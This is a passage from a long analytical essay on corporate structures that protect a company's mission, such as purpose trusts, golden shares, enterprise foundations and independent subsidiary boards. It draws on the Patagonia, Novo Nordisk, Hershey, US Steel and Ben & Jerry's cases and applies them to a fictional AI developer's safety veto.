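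The outdoor clothing company Patagonia shows the division at its simplest. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, considered selling it but could not be sure that a new owner would keep its values or its staff, as he wrote in a letter on the website of Patagonia. He thought a stock market listing would be a disaster. In September 2022 his family instead transferred the whole company to two new bodies, described in Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022). The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, and a nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective received all the rest. At the $3 billion valuation that Fortune (2022) reported, the division looked like this:

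| New owner | Share of equity | Value | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | 2% | $60 million | 100% |
| Holdfast Collective | 98% | $2.94 billion | None |

The trust elects the board and must approve changes to the charter. Holdfast receives the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest and spends them on environmental causes. The company expected these profits to be about $100 million a year. If the board spent $30 million of that each year on cleaner factories, Holdfast would receive $70 million and could not vote the directors out. A $6 billion bid for the company would double the value of Holdfast's stake to $5.88 billion, but Holdfast couldn't accept the bid on the company's behalf. The trustees could accept it, though they would have no personal share in the gain.

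An AI developer would want the same separation, with safety spending in place of cleaner factories. But the Chouinard family guides both the trust and Holdfast, so the same people influence the votes and the money. The family also gave the company away without needing outside investors to agree. It is not yet clear whether the structure can make trustees follow the founder's intentions if they never knew him.

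### What new investors dilute

AI developers need far more outside money than Patagonia did. Suppose Larkfield has 100 million shares worth $500 each and has sold 90 million of them as non-voting stock. The trust holds the other 10 million, which are worth $5 billion and carry all the votes.

Larkfield now needs $12.5 billion for data centres and sells 25 million new shares at the same price. The trust's stake is still worth $5 billion, but it falls from 10% of the company to 8%. If Larkfield pays out $1 billion in dividends, the trust receives $80 million instead of $100 million. Whether the trust keeps its control depends on the votes attached to the shares.

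| Votes attached to the shares | Trust's equity after the sale | Trust's votes after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| New shares have none | 8% | 100% |
| One for each new share and each trust share | 8% | 28.6% |
| One for each new share, ten for each trust share | 8% | 80% |

If each new share carries the same number of votes as each of the trust's, the trust loses control in a single round of fundraising. Giving the trust's shares ten votes each only delays the loss. After four such rounds, investors would hold 100 million votes, as many as the trust, which would no longer have a majority.

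A right to elect directors avoids this problem. Larkfield's charter could give the trust a single special share that elects four of the seven directors, however many other shares exist. New fundraising would dilute any claim the trust has on profits but would not reduce the number of directors it elects. However, fundraising would make the company more dependent on investors who can refuse to fund the next round.

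Shareholders or others may still be able to amend, bypass or abolish a mission guardian's powers, through either an override clause that allows this or a gap in the charter that has the same effect. *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital firm Variant, points out that a Delaware company generally can't amend away the special rights of a class of stock without that class's approval. But a merger or a move to another state may get around such protections. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required a two-thirds vote for certain changes. In 2024, the Court of Chancery let the company move to Nevada on a simple majority because the clause did not mention moving. Larkfield's charter should therefore require the trust's consent to mergers, conversions and moves as well as amendments.

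### A veto, board seats or all the votes

A trust can hold rights of different strengths. A golden share, which has little or no claim on profits, can carry a veto over acts listed in the charter. The right to elect directors is stronger, and owning all the voting stock, as Patagonia's trust does, is the strongest. However, a weaker right can stop a single release faster than owning all the voting stock.

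| Right | How the trust could stop Larkfield's launch | Time needed after learning of the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden share with a veto over releases | Refuse consent | Hours | Covers only listed acts |
| Election of four of seven directors | Get all four to vote for a delay, replacing any who refuse | A day or two if they agree, perhaps two weeks or more if not | One defector can defeat it |
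| All the voting stock | Replace as many directors as necessary, then have the board order a delay | Perhaps two or three days with replacements ready | Still has to act through a board |

Delaware law lets the holder of all the votes remove directors by written consent, without calling a meeting, unless the charter forbids that or protects the directors' terms. A trust with all the voting stock can therefore replace directors quickly if it has people willing to serve at short notice. Unlike a trust with four seats, it can also withstand losing three directors' votes.

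The golden share is quick only if its terms are good. Businesses that adopt one to protect their mission usually want to prevent a sale or a change to the ownership structure. Gary reports that a former owner of the German retailer Waschbär chose the golden share model for his succession because he wanted to preserve the company's values and purpose. Extending the veto to product launches goes further. Variant recommends a right to block a release once a defined risk threshold is crossed, because if the guardian has only a right to be consulted, the board can hear its objections and launch anyway.

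For Larkfield, the list of acts should include any loosening of the frontier safety policy. It should also cover releases by subsidiaries and licensees, so that the chief executive can't hand the model to a partner to launch. The charter should require consent in advance and treat silence as refusal. If the chief executive launches without consent, the trust would have to ask the Court of Chancery for an injunction. The court can hear urgent cases within days, but that may be too late if the company has already published the weights.

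A veto is poorly suited to gradual changes. The trust can't use one to make Larkfield hire more testers, replace a reckless chief executive or pay managers for caution, but directors can do all of these. A founder who is serious about safety would probably give the trust both a veto over releases and a majority of the board seats.

### The same shares in founders' hands

Founders have used these tools for themselves far more often than for a mission. Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and most belong to Mark Zuckerberg. Class B made up 13.5% of the company's stock in April 2026 but 60.9% of its votes, based on the share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026). According to Variant, a majority of outside shareholders in 2024 wanted to give the lead independent director power over the board's agenda, but Zuckerberg opposed the idea and his votes alone defeated it.

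Alphabet, Google's parent, has ten-vote shares, one-vote shares and non-voting shares. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the ten-vote shares were 6.9% of the total and carried 58.9% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together controlled 52.7% of the votes. The non-voting class lets Alphabet issue stock without reducing their control, just as Larkfield's non-voting shares protect its trust's control. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI, objects that the company was able to create the non-voting class mainly because of insiders' ten-vote shares.

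At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Elon Musk's position is stronger still. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from June 2026, put his share of the votes after its stock offering at about 82.4%. An earlier draft put his equity at about 42%, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). His Class B shares also carry a separate right to elect most of the board, which the Council of Institutional Investors put at 51% of directors (CII, 2026). In a letter to the company, the council objected that this right would last as long as a single Class B share remained. The special share that protects Larkfield's trust from dilution carries the same kind of right.

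Meta's directors argue in its *Proxy Statement* (2026) that the company's share structure lets them and the managers focus on the long term. The argument has some merit, because a founder whom nobody can dismiss could accept a $600 million loss to repair a model, where a hired chief executive might fear for her job. But nobody could make the founder accept the loss, and he would usually bear part of it himself. A founder who owned 42% of Larkfield would bear $252 million. A trustee with no stock would lose nothing and would also have a legal duty to follow the trust's purpose.

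A founder can still control a company through a purpose trust if she appoints her friends as trustees and her brother as the only enforcer. Outsiders could not detect this from the voting figures. They would need to read the trust agreement to learn who chooses the trustees and who can sue them.

### What adoption costs, and when to do it

The cheapest protection is a charter clause that requires more than an ordinary majority to change the company's mission. Variant, which invests in start-ups, thinks investors ask for almost nothing in return for accepting it when they negotiate terms. Even so, a 2024 study by Jens Dammann found that only four of the nineteen public benefit corporations listed in the United States had such a clause. Variant thinks raising money would become progressively harder with a veto, then foundation control, then a perpetual trust holding all the votes.

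One cost is that investors may pay less for shares without votes. If they demanded a 5% discount, Larkfield would sell its 25 million new shares at $475 each instead of $500 and raise $625 million less, slightly more than the delay to its faulty model would cost. Founders who want to be paid for their voting shares also need a buyer. Organically Grown first used a loan from RSF Social Finance, a social lender, to buy half of its voting stock, which gave the trust control. It raised more money by selling non-voting shares with a 5% annual dividend. It then used its earnings to buy more voting shares, a method that would not suit an AI developer that still loses money.

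The best time to adopt a structure is before outsiders have votes. When a company starts, its founders can write any share classes into the charter without anyone else's agreement. If new investors then get a fifth of the votes in each funding round, the founders' share falls to 80%, 64%, 51.2% and, after the fourth round, 41%. By then the founders need outside votes to amend the charter, and investors in private companies often negotiate a separate veto over such changes.

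Those investors would have good reason to refuse. If a bidder offered $60 billion for Larkfield when it was worth $50 billion, outsiders with 59% of the stock would gain $5.9 billion. A trust with the power to reject the bid could deny them that gain, so they would probably want compensation for agreeing to that power.

A court can overrule founders even while they still have a majority. The two men who controlled Craigslist, the classified advertising site, adopted a poison pill to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from pushing the company to make more money. The pill made it ruinously expensive for a shareholder to increase its stake. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not protect its culture at shareholders' expense. A PBC's directors would have a better defence today, but they might still have to argue it in court.

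A company that can't put strong protection in place at the start can still write it into the charter then, to take effect later. Variant suggests tying each stage to a milestone such as a funding round, a level of model capability or a stock market listing. Anthropic took this approach in 2023, when its Trust could initially elect one of five directors and was due to elect a majority later. The charter has to make the later stages hard to cancel, because investors will have most reason to renegotiate just before control passes to the trust. Investors who buy after the schedule is in place know its terms and can pay less for their shares if they dislike them.

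## Foundations and golden shares that have used their powers

Bodies other than ordinary investors have tried to use control rights like these at three large companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the drug maker's board in 2025. The trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, tried to sell the company in 2002, until Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court. The US government has held a golden share in US Steel since 2025, and says it kept a plant running by threatening a veto. These disputes were about money or jobs, not dangerous products, but they are still useful evidence of how quickly such rights work and who is harmed when they are used.

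### Novo Nordisk's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, established in Denmark in 1924, is an enterprise foundation, which means it holds a controlling stake in a business. It spends its money on health and science. In a statement, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it held more than 25% of the shares and more than 70% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Its share of the votes is larger because one class of shares has ten times the votes of the listed ones. With that majority, the Foundation can choose every director whom shareholders elect, while employees elect four more.

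In 2025 Novo was losing American customers to Eli Lilly and to pharmacies selling cheaper copies of its drugs. The board announced in May that the chief executive would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the Foundation and once ran the company, joined the board as an observer as part of that change, according to Fortune (2025). BioSpace reported that the Foundation and the directors had first disagreed about replacing the chief executive, then about how to change the board. The directors wanted to add a few people with new skills, but the Foundation wanted a faster and much larger change because Sørensen thought the board had been too slow to grasp what was happening in the United States.

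On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides could not agree and that, because the Foundation had most of the votes, the board would call a special shareholders' meeting. Seven of the twelve directors, including the chair, said they would not stand again. Shareholders met 24 days later and elected Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

Twenty-four days is quick for a company with 78,500 employees, but it would have been three days too late for Larkfield, the fictional developer with a launch three weeks away. The 24 days also exclude the months of argument beforehand. And the Foundation met little resistance, because the directors knew they would lose a vote and left without contesting it.

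It is hard to tell how much the intervention affected Novo's share price. The shares had already fallen 36% that year when the company announced the change, and they fell another 1.4% that day. By February 2026 they had fallen 49% in twelve months, according to Jacobsen and Rasmussen in *Novo Nordisk nomme deux vétérans de l'industrie pharmaceutique*, but competition explains much of that. A clearer drawback is that Sørensen now chairs both the company and the body that is supposed to oversee it. He promised to look after the interests of all shareholders, but Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held 1.6% of the company, was apparently not convinced. It abstained on his election in November and again on his re-election in March, citing concerns about shareholder protection, according to Chopping (2026) in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*. Sørensen told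 investors that the Foundation did not want to govern this way in the long term, and he plans to stay for only two to three years.

The most worrying part for an AI developer is that the Foundation pushed the company to move faster when a competitor pulled ahead. It had no reason to do otherwise, since its grants depend partly on Novo's success and nobody had accused the company of rushing out an unsafe drug. Regulators must also approve Novo's medicines before it can sell them, so the Foundation does not have to be the last check on a dangerous product, whereas Larkfield's guardian might have to be.

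### Hershey's trustees and the attorney general

Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, set up a charitable trust about a century ago to pay for a residential school for disadvantaged children. In 2002 the trust held 31% of the company's common stock and 77% of the votes, according to Convenience Store News' *Pennsylvania Looks to Block Hershey Sale*.

On 25 July 2002, the trust company announced that it was exploring a sale of its controlling stake to meet its duty to diversify, Education Week (2002) reported. Trustees normally have a legal duty to spread a charity's money across many investments, so that one company's troubles can't ruin the charity. The Hershey trustees had not done this, and in 2016 the company still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, according to Fortune (2016). The trustees' job was to educate children, and keeping Hershey independent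 was not obviously part of it.

Former pupils and people in the town of Hershey objected at once. The company employed about 6,200 people in the area. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, sided with the objectors. He could sue because the trust, unlike Patagonia's, was charitable.

On 19 August, at Fisher's request, Judge Warren Morgan ordered the trustees to explain why they should not have to disclose the sale process and face a hearing on any sale, according to his ruling in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*. Fisher filed another petition four days later. In early September, Morgan temporarily barred the sale because it might do irreparable harm to the town, according to PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale*. The trust's lawyer told an appeal court that Fisher was exceeding his authority and intruding on the trustees' lawful powers,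 Fox News reported.

By then Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, had bid $12.5 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes had together bid about $10.2 billion. On 17 September, less than eight weeks after announcing the plan, the trustees gave it up. Morgan later dismissed his injunction as moot but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice if it ever again intended to sell control, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*.

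In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated how much shareholders lost when the trustees cancelled the Hershey sale. They looked at how the share price moved when the sale was announced and when it was cancelled, and compared those movements with what the wider market would have predicted. They put the loss at about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. The estimate counts only investors' money, not whatever the town gained by keeping its jobs.

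An official with no stake in Hershey therefore imposed a cost several times larger than the $600 million Larkfield would lose by delaying its launch, and the company carried on. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that an outsider can enforce an expensive refusal. But Fisher was defending thousands of identifiable jobs in a state he hoped to govern, whereas an official who prevented a cyberattack would have trouble identifying the voters he had protected.

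Trustees can also weaken their own position. In 2016 Mondelez, a snack maker, offered $23 billion for Hershey, and Hershey's board unanimously refused. The trust then held 81% of the votes, so nobody could buy the company without its approval. Even so, Fortune (2016) judged that Hershey's defences looked weaker than before, partly because of an investigation into the trust. Mondelez dropped its bid about two months later.

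Larkfield's founder could spare her trustees the dilemma the Hershey trustees faced by stating in the trust's terms that they should keep the voting shares regardless of the price offered. A golden share with no claim on profits makes this easier because it has little market value to diversify.

### The government's veto at US Steel

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, completed its purchase of US Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025. President Donald Trump had vowed to block the deal but approved it after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a golden share. The share carries no financial stake, but its holder appoints one director. Certain decisions also require the holder's written consent, including closing or idling plants, moving production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment and moving the headquarters, according to the Associated Press's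 *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). The charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time.

The first test of the golden share came within three months. In early September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, though it promised not to lay off the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that Trump would use the golden share. On 19 September US Steel reversed its decision. The White House said it had blocked the move "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025).

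U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, denied that Trump had vetoed anything at Granite City but conceded that the company would need approval to close a plant (CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). He later said that the golden share had not changed the company's strategy (Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026)). When a reporter asked Lutnick in June 2026 whether the government had used the share, he answered "a little bit" and described informal conversations with managers who were thinking about cuts (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

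Both accounts can be true if the threat was enough and Trump never had to formally refuse consent. The White House has an interest in claiming the credit, while Burritt wants to get along with the White House without looking weak. But US Steel dropped its plan within weeks of announcing it and would not describe the "solution" it had found, so the threat probably mattered.

Complying also seems to have cost US Steel little. The company had already promised to keep paying the workers, so closing the line would have saved less than a normal closure. In December it announced that it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel (U. S. Steel, 2025). It said the golden share had nothing to do with this, according to SMM's *US Steel Restarts Blast Furnace at Granite City Works* (2025). Production resumed in March 2026 with 400 new employees, Manufacturing Dive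 reported. The government has not yet kept a plant open through years of losses.

The right also has gaps. Its protection expires in 2027 for Granite City and in 2035 for the other plants. The share doesn't stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants within the United States. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share a "wild card" for workers under a president who does not define himself by his support for unions (Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026)). The steelworkers' union did not rely on the share. It obtained a commitment to $4.5 billion of investment in a tentative contract, which it said gave workers more security than the national security agreement alone, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026).

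A plant closure is also much easier to veto than a model release. US Steel announced its plan in advance, anyone in Granite City could see whether the plant was running, and the government only had to keep things as they were. Larkfield could prepare a launch in secret, so whoever held a golden share there would need a source of information inside the company. The government arranged one at US Steel in November, two months after the dispute over Granite City. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the consent rights to a Commerce Department official and appointed one of the department's lawyers to the board.

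### What studies of enterprise foundations found

Three cases can't show how companies with such owners usually fare. Most of the research on that question comes from Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other kinds of owner. The foundations kept their stakes much longer. Their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour.

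They also tended to survive longer. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* claims that industrial (or enterprise) foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. This comparison needs care because a foundation is not a company. It can outlast a business it owns, and its founder usually meant it to be permanent.

On average, these companies have been about as profitable as other companies, or slightly more so. Economists had expected them to be badly run, since a foundation's board members do not get richer when the managers perform well. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, calls the model financially sustainable but warns that it depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

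Research on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 found that companies tended to perform better when their foundations kept an identity more separate from the company's, for example by having different people on the two boards. Novo Nordisk reduced that separation when Sørensen became chair of both the foundation and the company.

Executives and directors keep their jobs longer under foundation ownership, according to *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023), but this finding is harder to interpret. Patient owners may be giving good managers time, or unaccountable owners may be tolerating bad ones. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* takes the second possibility seriously, because foundation boards do not answer to investors and outside supervision is uneven. Low turnover could help or hurt a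 safety mandate, since it would protect a reckless chief executive as well as a cautious one.

A bigger problem is selection. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, often because they have no heir who wants to run it, want to save tax or already care about the long term. Suppose that out of 1,000 companies, half fail young, at an average age of eight, and the rest last 60 years on average. Founders of 50 of the long-lived companies hand them to foundations after 20 years. Those 50 will last 60 years on average and the other 950 about 33, even if foundation ownership has no effect. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry, but they can't easily account for differences in the founders' characters.

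Thomsen et al. added in a correction that nine industrial foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, had helped to fund the project. The grants guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom, and the results may well be right, but replication by people with other funding would be very valuable.

### Whether long survival is evidence for a safety veto

The Danish foundations mostly live off their companies. A foundation that owns a quarter of a drug maker has more to give away when the drugs sell well, so it rarely has to choose between its mission and the company's profits. A guardian that blocked Larkfield's launch would be making the company poorer to protect strangers. The two bodies that did force a company or its owners to accept an unwelcome decision had no money in it:

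| Who acted | What they wanted | Stake in the company's profits | Time from the first public step to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | A faster response to a competitor | More than 25% of the shares | 24 days |
| Pennsylvania's attorney general | To keep jobs in Hershey | None | Under eight weeks |
| US government | To keep a steel plant working | None | Under three weeks |

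Defenders of foundation ownership can fairly reply that lasting for decades in a competitive market is a hard test. Over a century, a foundation-owned company faces recessions, price wars, takeover bids and managers who want more freedom. If outside control crippled these companies, rivals would have beaten them, and if investors refused to buy shares with little voting power, Novo Nordisk could not have become one of Europe's most valuable companies. The Hershey trust has also kept control through two very large takeover bids. This is strong evidence against the common claim that no company can raise money and compete while someone other than its investors controls the board.

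The studies of foundation-owned companies are much weaker evidence about vetoes that give up profit. They record how long companies lived and how much they earned, but not how often their owners turned down profits to protect outsiders. If foundations that blocked profitable products tended to ruin their companies, the surviving companies would be those whose foundations never did so, and they would look just as healthy as they do now.

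A delay that cost Larkfield $600 million would take 1.2% of its value. Hershey's shareholders lost far more, relative to the size of their company, when the sale collapsed, so Larkfield could probably afford a single veto. But Hershey's shareholders lost a gain they had not yet received, and the company kept selling chocolate. Larkfield would lose sales while its competitors kept launching, and its guardian might have to ask for the same sacrifice with later models.

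## Independent boards inside a parent company: Ben &amp; Jerry's and DeepMind

The US government's rights at US Steel come with a share in the company. Most founders who sell a whole company leave its guardian no such share, but they can make the buyer promise in the sale contract that a separate board will keep certain powers. Unilever, the consumer goods group, made such a promise when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014.

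A company's sole owner can normally elect its directors, sell its assets and rewrite its bylaws, the internal rules subordinate to its charter. Under this kind of contract, the owner agrees to limits on how it uses those powers. If the owner breaks the agreement, someone has to sue to enforce it, but the company it made the promise to is now its own subsidiary.

### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted potential buyers, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). Under the *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000), a Unilever subsidiary offered $43.60 a share. The founders said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped the company would expand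 its role in society under Unilever (Food Online, 2000).

The deal left Ben & Jerry's with a board of eleven that had only the powers the contract gave it. Unilever filled two seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of them asked it to. Fried and Reiter describe this division of powers:

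| Matter | Who controlled it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | Independent board | "Primary responsibility" for preserving and enhancing the company's historical mission |
| Brand | Independent board | Could stop the chief executive from using the trademark in ways a majority "reasonably determines" to be inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity |
| Charity | Independent board | Divided up the company's annual donations, guaranteed for at least ten years |
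| Chief executive | Unilever | Appointed after "good faith consultation" with one or two directors |
| Budget, operations and anything else | Unilever | "Primary responsibility" for financial and operational matters, and for whatever the contract did not give to the board |

The phrase "primary responsibility" appears on both sides of the table. Selling a trademark is both a brand matter and a financial transaction, so each side could claim the decision. Unilever also controlled the staff through the chief executive, so the directors had nobody of their own to carry out a decision he disliked.

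The contract offered some protection by stating that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitling Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. Food Online reported that two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's own expense. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said the board was permanent and that it wasn't "like Unilever can run out the clock". His words appear in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the company's charity and the former independent directors filed in their current lawsuit.

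### Two decades of private settlement

For about twenty years, Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private. The board approved ice-cream flavours that supported progressive causes. It also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

In 2008 Ben & Jerry's chief executive, a Unilever appointee, proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors decided that the closure would conflict with the social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. Of the board's successes, this one most resembles blocking a model release, because the parent gave up a saving that its appointee wanted. However, this account comes from the directors' 2022 complaint, and Unilever may have had other reasons for keeping the plant open.

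Even then, Fried and Reiter note, the directors sometimes considered suing. But naming an ice-cream flavour for a cause cost Unilever little and probably helped sales, so the two sides seldom had much reason to fight.

### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's directors told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger kept selling there. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location.

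On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had a sentence added, without the directors' agreement, saying that the company would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The employees who ran the website worked for him, so the directors had to send their own statement to NBC News.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of a company then worth about $150 billion. Seven Republican senators urged Unilever to reverse the decision, and Zinger sued. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who was buying Unilever shares, told chief executive Alan Jope to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's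 board in July 2022.

Fried and Reiter count almost $10 billion of lost market value among the consequences. The loss is weak evidence against the directors, because Unilever published disappointing results the same week and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Jope announced his retirement in September 2022, after both the Israel dispute and an unpopular attempt to buy part of the drug maker GSK. The lawsuits and political attacks are easier to trace to the directors' decision.

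### The right to sell

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the occupied territories. He received the Hebrew trademarks but not the English ones, and the right to register Arabic ones. Before the directors' decision he had held a licence that needed renewing, but the settlement let him sell the ice cream indefinitely.

The directors sued on 5 July, after the sale had closed, to stop it from taking effect. They said the sale conflicted with the company's "core values", according to Van Voris (2022), and relied on their authority over the brand and the use of its trademark. Unilever answered that it had kept primary responsibility for financial and operational decisions, so it was entitled to make the deal. The directors' veto over trademarks also had a gap, because as written it applied to actions by the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's,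 and Unilever had made this sale itself.

A second argument was over whether the mission covered Israel at all, and a reasonable judge could have ruled for either side. Fried and Reiter say it did not. The contract let the mission evolve only in ways consistent with its history, and its eleven listed priorities were about matters such as sustainability, charity and farming. The company's articles also described the mission as "nonpartisan", and in 2000 Ben & Jerry's had promised to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. But the same articles included language about eliminating injustices in "international communities", and the company had campaigned over the Gulf War long before Unilever bought it.

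In August 2022 a federal judge, Andrew Carter, refused to block the sale because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, even though the parties had agreed in the contract that a breach would cause such harm. The two sides settled in December, so no judge had to decide the case. Unilever promised to respect the directors' authority, to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. Unilever could reject her choice of groups on reasonable grounds. It did so, and in March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that the decision was reasonable.

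### Statements, the chief executive and the charity's money

The directors sued again in November 2024. They allege that Unilever blocked a December 2023 statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board if they published it. They also say Unilever stopped a post for Donald Trump's inauguration because the post named him. Unilever denies the claims, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

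If the allegations are accurate, Unilever mostly used powers it had kept. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, in February 2024 a senior Unilever executive told Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, to "fix your board", and warned that unless the directors changed, the executive would remove them or dismiss Stever. In March 2025 Unilever told the directors that it intended to replace Stever and gave them four days to respond, before anyone had formed the committee it was supposed to consult. Even a proper consultation would not have given the directors the power to veto the decision.

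The foundation depended on Unilever in the same way. The directors could decide how to divide its contributions, but Unilever sent the money. In 2025 Unilever demanded the first audit of the foundation in 24 years, then stopped paying, saying the trustees were resisting basic oversight. The foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing and was a pretext. Unilever was giving about $5 million a year and had a legitimate interest in where it went, so the demand alone proves little, though the timing looks worse because a lawsuit was under way.

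Greenfield left Ben & Jerry's in September 2025 after 47 years. He said Unilever had stifled the company's independence to speak up on social issues (Chapman, 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry’s quits*).

### How Magnum emptied the board

Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Within days Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's. One change limited Class I directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Another required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January and that the other two were linked to Magnum and Unilever.

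The contract provided that the owner "shall not otherwise remove" a director without a majority request. The former directors argue that disqualifying someone is removing them, while Magnum argues that it set conditions for holding the office, which an owner may do by amending the bylaws. Magnum told Reuters that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and with ordinary corporate governance (Marrow, in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). On the wording alone, the directors seem to have the better case, because a promise not to remove them would protect them very little if the owner could write a rule that only they failed to meet.

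The purge also exposed a weakness in boards that choose their own members. Once the last Class I director had left, nobody remained to choose a successor. In August 2026 Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely, according to Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. Cohen says the company added the three improperly, while a spokesperson said their appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors have backgrounds in social justice, civil rights and free speech, according to Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*. They may well be sincere about protecting that mission, but the parent started the process that appointed them, and they know what happened to their predecessors.

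Days before that announcement, on 21 August, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the Class I directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, because the contract's exhaustive list of the board's powers did not include a right to sue (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026)). He did not find that Unilever had respected the board's authority, and he acknowledged a tension between the authority the contract gave the board and the limits it put on suing. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and some disputes over money also continue.

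In September, Magnum accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). In October, the founders were exploring a deal to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares. The deal would need Magnum's approval, and Magnum says the brand is not for sale (Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*).

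### Reckless guardians or a broken promise

Fried and Reiter call the arrangement a spectacular failure that caused "double trouble". The directors hurt Unilever's investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Zinger ended up with permanent rights instead of a licence. Fried and Reiter treat the case as a warning about any guardian that investors can't dismiss. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

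Cohen, Greenfield and the former directors say the independent board did its job and the parent company broke its word. At least one investor also blames the parent. Whitney Nguyen of NorthStar told Reuters that the owners had "dismantled the brand's social mission which, for us as investors, is the brand equity", Fortune (2026) reported.

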